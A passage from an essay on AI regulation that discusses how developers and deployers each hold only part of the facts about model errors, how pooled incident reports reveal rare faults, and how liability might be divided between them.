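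Governments need both rules on how AI is used and safeguards from developers. When the harm is accidental, as when a benefits office makes wrong decisions using AI, the deployer is an identifiable organisation, and rules on use can work much as they do for other dangerous equipment. If an attacker hides their identity, governments have to rely on the developer's safeguards before the attack and on the target's defences during it.

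### When neither company can see the whole system

A careful developer and a careful deployer can still miss a danger when each knows only part of what creates it. The AI company in the finance example may know how often its model misreads a number, but not that the city has connected the model to a bank. The city knows about the bank but can't inspect the model, and even if it could, it would learn little from the billions of parameters.

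The city can test the model on old invoices, but ruling out rare errors takes a large number of them. If the model makes no mistakes on 3,000 invoices, the city can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in 1,000 (the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). To rule out an error rate of one in 100,000, the city would need to test 300,000 invoices with no mistakes. An office that handles 3,000 a month would take more than eight years to collect that many, and by then the supplier would have replaced the model many times.

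Pooling reports from many offices makes rare errors easier to detect. If a model makes a particular error once in every 100,000 invoices, a single office sees it about once every three years and puts it down to bad luck, while a thousand offices together see it about once a day. Somebody who received all their reports would soon notice what the errors had in common, perhaps a particular supplier's layout, and could warn everyone who used the model. The developer is the obvious recipient, but it may not want to disclose the fault, so a regulator should also get copies.

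Deployers also need information from developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Useful documentation would give error rates for realistic tasks and name the uses the developer hasn't tested. Developers should also warn customers when an update changes a model's behaviour, because the customers' earlier tests may no longer apply.

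The remaining question is who is responsible when the developer and the deployer each had half of the facts. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent suggests one way to divide responsibility. A developer breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable result of its system and it has no reasonable safeguards against them, while a deployer breaks it by using a system to make them. A similar rule for payments would hold the developer responsible for failing to disclose an error rate it knew about, and the city for connecting the model to its bank without a limit. This division doesn't work for downloaded models, because their developer may never learn who is using them. A city that runs one has no supplier to warn it, so it would have to find the faults itself or join with other cities to pay someone who can.
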